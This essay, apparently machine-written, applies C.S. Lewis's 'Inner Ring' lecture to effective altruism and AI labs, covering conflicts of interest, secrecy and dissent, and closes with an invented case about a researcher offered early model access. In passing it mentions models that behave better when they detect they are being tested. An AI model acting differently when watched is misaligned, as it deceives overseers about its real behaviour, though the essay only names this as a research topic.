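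Trying to enter the ring can also hurt a person's work. A LessWrong reader imagined three artists who begin equally good. The first wins a prize because her parents know the judges, the second wins nothing, and the third wins the prize after years of cultivating the judges. The reader expected the first to have done best after ten years and the third worst, because cultivating judges is a part-time job that leaves less time for art. This is a guess, and in some fields one prize might fund ten years of work. But it gives somebody without connections a practical reason to follow Lewis's advice, even if the ring's rewards are real.

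### Ignore it, use it or fight it

Venkatesh Rao, a writer on organisations, thinks people should learn to use rings. In a Twitter thread on the lecture, he argued that Lewis understood the dangers of the inner circle but missed its main attraction, knowledge of how things really work. Rao also classed Lewis's advice as a strategy for the "Clueless", a term from Rao's 2009 essay *The Gervais Principle*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review The Gervais Principle*, Rao divides an organisation into ambitious "Sociopaths", over-performing "Clueless" people whom the Sociopaths promote into middle management, and "Losers" who do the bare minimum. In these terms, Lewis's sound craftsman is Clueless because he works hard for an organisation that other people run for their own benefit.

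Ben Hoffman, in *Inner Ring as Adversary*, agrees with Rao that Lewis leaves people defenceless, but denies that there is anything inside a ring worth using. Lewis's newcomers get in by going along with a friendly insider's hint that they break a rule. From this, Hoffman concludes that a ring consists only of people who have broken rules together and who stay together by agreeing not to notice their guilt. In his view, people who join learn only that the hinted benefits do not exist, while people who ignore the ring fail to protect themselves from a dangerous enemy. Hoffman credits the novelist Ayn Rand with seeing both points.

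Some of Hoffman's readers disputed the claim that rings are empty. One said that they offer capital, influence and strategically useful information. Another had wanted to join two organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, Leverage Research and later Constellation, to learn specific things, though this reader granted that Lewis might not count groups with a declared membership as rings. Hoffman replied that he had learned more from Leverage as a complete outsider than from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and where he had spent a year or two in a fairly central clique. His experience suggests that outsiders can sometimes get the knowledge without joining, but it is only one person's experience of two organisations.

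Rao and Hoffman are partly describing different things. Rao's claim fits rings in Lewis's broad sense, which form around useful people, who are bound to know things, while Hoffman's fits the pure form that exists to exclude. Hoffman also treats Lewis's warning as a definition. Lewis expected the corrupting hint to reach some of his students, but he never said that every ring recruits by it. Neither writer quite describes Lewis's policy. Lewis objected to the wish to get in, not to membership, so a good doctor is still free to join the committee that decides things if she has something to contribute.

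Still, Rao and Hoffman have found a gap in Lewis's argument. He says that rings build up the influence which "fights for the profession as a whole against the public", and that sound craftsmen take no part in this, but he does not say who should stop it. A surgeon who looks after her own patients and leaves hospital politics to others may be doing what he recommends while the ring covers up someone else's mistakes.

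Critics have also asked whether Lewis was in a position to give this advice. One LessWrong reader summarized Hoffman's complaint as being that Lewis and Rao already belonged to an inner ring, the educated elite, and carefully avoided saying so. Hoffman himself argues that advice to be an honest craftsman does not apply to university students, who do not study to be artisans. In his view, a degree mostly admits people to a privileged class, and graduates who think of themselves as craftsmen help hide this. In the discussion, he relied on economist Bryan Caplan's argument that schooling does little to make people better at their jobs.

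The reply on LessWrong was that Lewis had told the students he expected them to go into hospitals, the law, the Church, schools, businesses and colleges. People can do all of these jobs well or badly, and can get better at them by trying. Caplan might be right that universities teach few useful skills, but the work graduates go on to do could still require skill. Hoffman answered that fewer jobs required a degree in the 1940s, and that students then were a much smaller elite. That may be so, but doctors from a small elite still have to treat patients, and the reply seems right that the advice suited its audience.

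The complaint about Lewis's own position is stronger when it concerns the risk of following his advice. By 1944 he had held his Oxford fellowship for nineteen years, and he was unlikely to lose it for turning down a lunch invitation. A junior doctor whose next post depends on a consultant's recommendation would risk much more, and Lewis did not tell the students how much they should be prepared to lose.

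## Insiders and outsiders in effective altruism and AI labs

Some readers have applied the lecture to their own circles. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, the effort to stop advanced AI from doing great harm. A writer on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, argued that the movement's funding system is an inner ring.

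The post begins with Hoffman's praise of Ayn Rand and quotes several paragraphs of Lewis, then leaves readers to work out how this applies to effective altruists or to the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. One reader thought it rude to open with a strong claim, make people scroll through a long quotation and then offer no argument. Another, who had read nearly all the earlier posts that the writer linked to, agreed that jobs in the movement are hard to get and offer rewards besides pay, but doubted that anyone could build a movement without such dynamics. In November 2022 the writer added a note saying that the post came from a difficult period. The writer still agreed with its basic point but regretted some of the presentation.

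The charge is plausible if it means only that a few people who know each other have a lot of influence over grants. That would be a ring in Lewis's broad sense, and he thought such rings were unavoidable. Funders with limited money have to reject some applicants, so a critic would need to show more than rejections, for example that strangers with good proposals lose to friends with weaker ones.

*Inner Rings and EA*, a short post on the same forum, is more useful because its writer describes their own motives. They had always thought of the movement's jargon as a trade-off between quicker discussion and putting off newcomers. After reading Lewis on how rings use slang and nicknames as passwords, they began to see the jargon as a way of showing who belongs. The writer had also worked very hard to get a job at an effective altruist organisation, expecting to relax once they had it. Instead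 they started wanting a new role, and then a place in a more exclusive group of decision-makers.

This is the restlessness that Lewis predicted, though an ordinary ambitious person might also want a promotion. Ambition explains other parts of the confession less well. The writer had felt superior to friends who cared about houses and nice clothes, but now suspected that their own desire had been for "the fog of large whiteboards", much as Lewis's outsider wanted the tobacco smoke in the attic. They had neglected other relationships to make friends with effective altruists who seemed important. The writer thought the post was probably too cynical, and that they and others in the movement also had many noble motives.

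The post ends with a caricature of a newcomer who is sure that the people at these organisations know what is going on. He thinks that if he can just get a job at one, they will tell him all the secrets and let him read the private documents.

### Being in the know at Anthropic

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have secrets. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a large funder with close ties to effective altruism to join one of these labs, Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

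Carlsmith thought he was well suited to this work, and he wanted to see up close what he had been writing about for years. He also believed that labs can do some useful things more easily than anyone else, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He guessed that the company was good for the world on balance but was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He wrote that the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

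Before accepting the job, he settled what he could say in public. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he planned to keep the communications staff informally updated. If he could not do the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

He could not negotiate over how working at the company might affect his opinions. He thought the company might be something of an echo chamber and that people easily absorb the views of those around them. He took some comfort from having published his main views before he joined, and he meant to stay in touch with people who disagreed. But he would not promise that his views would never move closer to those of his colleagues, because he might learn something. That is reasonable, but if he does change his mind,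 outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he did so because of the evidence or because he worked there.

A reader asked why Carlsmith was willing to take shares in Anthropic. The reader argued that somebody who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying it isn't. Drake Thomas, who worked on Anthropic's team for the first stage of model training, replied that his own shares hardly affected his decisions. He had pledged half of them to charity. His colleagues held far more than he did and would give to similar causes, so he would have almost as much reason to want the company to succeed if he owned nothing. He could not remember ever thinking about his shares while arguing for something that would cost Anthropic money. He thought a person's social and professional surroundings distort judgement far more, and guessed that just living in Berkeley or San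 Francisco has at least ten times the effect.

Another reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never having consciously thought about the money was poor evidence that it had not influenced Thomas. Thomas agreed that outsiders had reason to doubt him. He said he was biased in many ways, and mentioned his social environment, his secure and prestigious job, his fear of saying something wrong or hurtful, and "inner ring dynamics of being in the know about things". He used Lewis's phrase without naming Lewis. He still felt quite sure that the shares accounted for a tiny part of the pressure on him.

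If Thomas cannot see how his shares affect his judgement, he probably cannot see how his friends affect it either, so he is badly placed to say which matters more. Lewis's appeal to his listeners' own experience had the same weakness. Thomas's admission is still useful, because few people volunteer that they enjoy being in the know. Comparing employees who kept their shares with employees who gave them up would give better evidence, although the two groups would probably differ in other ways.

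Someone else in the discussion accepted that friends and colleagues may distort judgement more than equity does, but thought a safety researcher should refuse the equity and also have a plan for dealing with the influence of friends. This seems right, because the smaller bias can still do harm. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to take the equity for now and keep thinking about it, because he could give a lot of it away and valued the freedom and security it would bring. He noted that an employee without shares might still keep quiet to protect a salary.

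A critic of Carlsmith's former employer had made a similar point, borrowed from Bryan Caplan, that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. The critic was therefore troubled that senior people at the funder were friends with senior people at Anthropic. Friendship is also a harder conflict to remove, because an employee can sell shares or give them away but can hardly stop liking their colleagues.

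### What secrets do to the people who have them

In 2026 Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on LessWrong that working at a lab severely distorts how safety researchers think. He argued that people at labs overestimate what insiders know and underestimate the relevance of work done outside, which resembles Lewis's complaint. He did not cite Lewis, however, and most of his examples have little to do with belonging. He wrote that researchers at labs have an incentive to do work that improves the product, and to avoid thinking too hard about how a method that works today might eventually fail. They come to assume that it is good for their company to go faster and win, a habit he considered especially bad at Anthropic. They also find it easy to justify tiny improvements to big projects when they could attempt something ambitious.

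Gao said that typical lab employees tend to underpredict both AI's progress and its more alarming failures. This is the most useful part of his case because others could check it by collecting forecasts. One reader replied that many people outside the labs make the same mistakes about progress. To show that the labs are to blame, Gao would have to show that employees predict worse than outsiders with similar expertise, and he did not make that comparison.

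In the replies, people compared Gao's complaint with a warning that Daniel Ellsberg gave Henry Kissinger in late 1968. Ellsberg was a military analyst who was advising Kissinger about the Vietnam War. He later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Kissinger was about to join the government and receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets*.

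Ellsberg told Kissinger that getting clearances would make him feel exhilarated at first, and then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without knowing the secret information existed. After about two weeks, he would forget he had ever lacked the information and think everyone else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn how often secret intelligence is wrong. In the meantime, whenever he listened to people without clearances, he would wonder what they would say if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said this is so tiring that people with clearances eventually stop listening to those without them. They also have to lie about what they know, so they start to treat outsiders only as people to manage.

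Kissinger listened soberly, but he did not have the clearances yet. After the United States invaded Cambodia in 1970, Ellsberg urged him to read the Pentagon Papers, and Kissinger asked whether there was anything to learn from them, since "we make policy very differently now".

Someone who replied to Gao said that the warning matched their own experience and that, unfortunately, most lab employees have been at a lab for less than two or three years. If Ellsberg's timetable applies to them, most have been there long enough to start ignoring outsiders but haven't yet had time to learn why that is a mistake.

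Ellsberg and Lewis describe different dangers. Lewis's newcomer goes wrong because he longs to be inside, but Ellsberg's official may go wrong without that longing, because he has learned real secrets. Lewis's remedy of making the work one's only aim would not protect this official, who would still read the secret reports. The comparison with labs is also imperfect. An employee who has used an unreleased model knows more than outsiders about what it can do, and may be right to discount their guesses. But that knowledge gives the employee no advantage when an outsider argues that a safety test measures the wrong thing. Models also tend to be released eventually, so lab employees have a chance to find out who guessed right.

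Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, described something closer to what Lewis had in mind. He had seen officials who opposed the war grow comfortable inside the government that was fighting it. When George Ball, a senior diplomat, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as their devil's advocate. They asked for his views from time to time and then escalated the war. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had heard him out. People also stayed silent to preserve their "effectiveness" for some later issue. Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it when his White House boss called him a favourite dove.

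A former OpenAI employee wrote on LessWrong that this was happening at the company. Though known for being outspoken, this person had often held back things that seemed true and important, to avoid causing trouble or losing credibility. Another reader could not see exactly what had gone wrong in Thomson's story, since the dissenters did at least get a hearing. Thomson himself conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet. A dissenter can check whether these hearings have any effect by tracking how many decisions change after them. If none change in a year, the dissenter is mostly helping colleagues feel fair-minded.

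### The fear of losing face

Holly Elmore thinks the pull of the AI labs reaches people who have never worked at one. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In June 2025 she told effective altruists, without mentioning Lewis, that they had a serious courage problem. She wrote that she saw fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing AI companies or talking about the danger in language the public could understand. In her view, they were afraid of losing legitimacy and losing face within "the inner circle", and many of them cared more about belonging to a technological elite than about what happened to the world.

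One person who agreed with her said they had struggled with this too, especially while working at OpenAI. They said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that doing so might kill everyone. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) makes a related complaint about policy organisations. Alfour thinks they care so much about respectability because they believe their problem is persuasion, when most politicians and members of the public have never heard that AI might cause human extinction.

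Other readers told Elmore that people might decline to join her for honest reasons. Some effective altruists think a pause now would increase the danger. One reader quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who had argued that a pause would achieve more later and that a voluntary pause too early could waste the opportunity. Elmore replied that Shulman had told her he was objecting to pauses by one country or company acting alone, and she dismissed the rest as excuses. But Shulman's argument could still be correct even if some people find it convenient.

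Elmore's charge is easier to test against what people say about the danger than against their views on a pause. Someone who sincerely thinks a pause is premature can still say in public that AI might kill everyone, but someone who fears losing face will probably avoid the subject. Carlsmith did well by this measure, since he gave his estimate of the danger in the same post that announced his new job. But he had not yet started work, and it would be stronger evidence if he said the same after five years.

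Another critic on the EA Forum guessed that at most one in ten safety researchers who join a lab will keep their original purpose long enough to make a difference. The guess drew on research into whether animal advocates should take jobs in government agencies. Carlsmith also took seriously the risk that researchers would lose that purpose.

### Circles outside the labs

People who stay outside the labs have circles of their own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and go out with one another, and who depend on a small group of funders. The largest, which Carlsmith left, is now called Coefficient Giving. It had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and it is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers quoted in the article warned that people who worry about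 AI turning against its makers may read too much into evidence of it.

Much of this exclusion is accidental in Lewis's sense. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on somebody he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Even so, this makes it harder for a stranger with a good idea to get in, and a team of acquaintances is less likely to hear that it is wrong.

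The article also supports some of what Gao said about labs. A former OpenAI employee described a large staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering before publication, and said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Gao thought LessWrong distorts judgement in roughly the opposite direction, though he considered it much closer to sane than the labs are. He recommended spending time in both places and trying to correct for each one's distortions. Another reader was suspicious of this advice, because anyone can look balanced by choosing which two extremes to stand between.

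A LessWrong post used the term "partial insiders" for people who are neither employees nor complete outsiders, such as auditors from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Its writer argued that being an insider combines many things. An employee may be able to study a model's internal workings, use the company's computers, learn what it will train next and talk to its leaders. They may also hold shares, be bound to secrecy and expect fewer party invitations after criticising the company. Labs choose to offer these as a package, and the writer wanted them to offer more of them separately, but granted that this would complicate security.

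The writer advised that researchers who think a project needs an insider should work out exactly which kinds of access it requires and then try to get those. This is also good advice for a reason the writer did not mention, which is that a researcher who can name the data she needs will know when she has enough. Ruth would have known she had enough if all she had wanted was the conservator's email.

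Other advice in the post would have worried Lewis. The writer encourages researchers to make a good impression on people at the labs and to ask friends there to vouch for them, and someone who does this for long enough may start to care about the good impression for its own sake. But the writer also tells them to keep criticising the labs and to be very reluctant to give up the right to publish, since the freedom to criticise may be their main advantage over employees.

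### An invented case: early access in return for silence

Suppose Colin works for a four-person non-profit that studies whether AI models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. A lab offers him six weeks with its next model before release. He will also get copies of the model from earlier in its training, which he has wanted for two years. In return, he must never publish anything about the model without the lab's consent, and he must not tell anyone outside his office that he has used it.

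Part of this offer would clearly help his work. With the earlier copies he could find out when the behaviour first appears, and the lab would still have time to fix any fault he found. Some of the silence would help too, because it would be reckless to publish a way around the model's safeguards before the lab had repaired them.

Other parts of the offer please Colin without helping his research. He would learn the model's codename and join a chat channel with eleven other testers, two of whom he has admired since he was a student. When people at parties speculated about the model, he could keep quiet, knowing more than they did. His director also thinks a funder will be more likely to renew their grant if they have access.

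Colin might sign for any of these reasons, so we would learn very little about his motives from his signature and more from what he asks for first. If he mainly wants to do the research, he will try to replace the permanent veto with a fixed delay, perhaps ninety days, and ask for permission to disclose that the agreement exists. He would accept the earlier copies even without the chat channel. If he heard that a rival group was getting the same access, he would be pleased that somebody could check his results, or at least not mind much. If he mainly wants to be inside, he will put off mentioning the veto because the woman who made the offer has been so friendly, and the news about the rival group will upset him.

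Even if the lab refuses to change its terms, Colin could honestly accept them if he thinks a private report is likely to get faults fixed. But he should decide beforehand what he will do if the lab ignores a serious fault, and how much editing he will accept, since the first request may be to soften a single adjective. Turning the offer down wouldn't prove that he is independent, because most of his friends distrust the labs and he might be giving up six useful weeks to keep their good opinion.

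Suppose Colin gets better terms and signs. In the fourth week, a graduate student who has never seen the model emails him to say that the test in his last paper can't distinguish a model that detects it is being watched from one that is just polite. His first thought is that she would not say this if she had seen what he has. He can check in an afternoon whether she is right, without telling her anything about the model.
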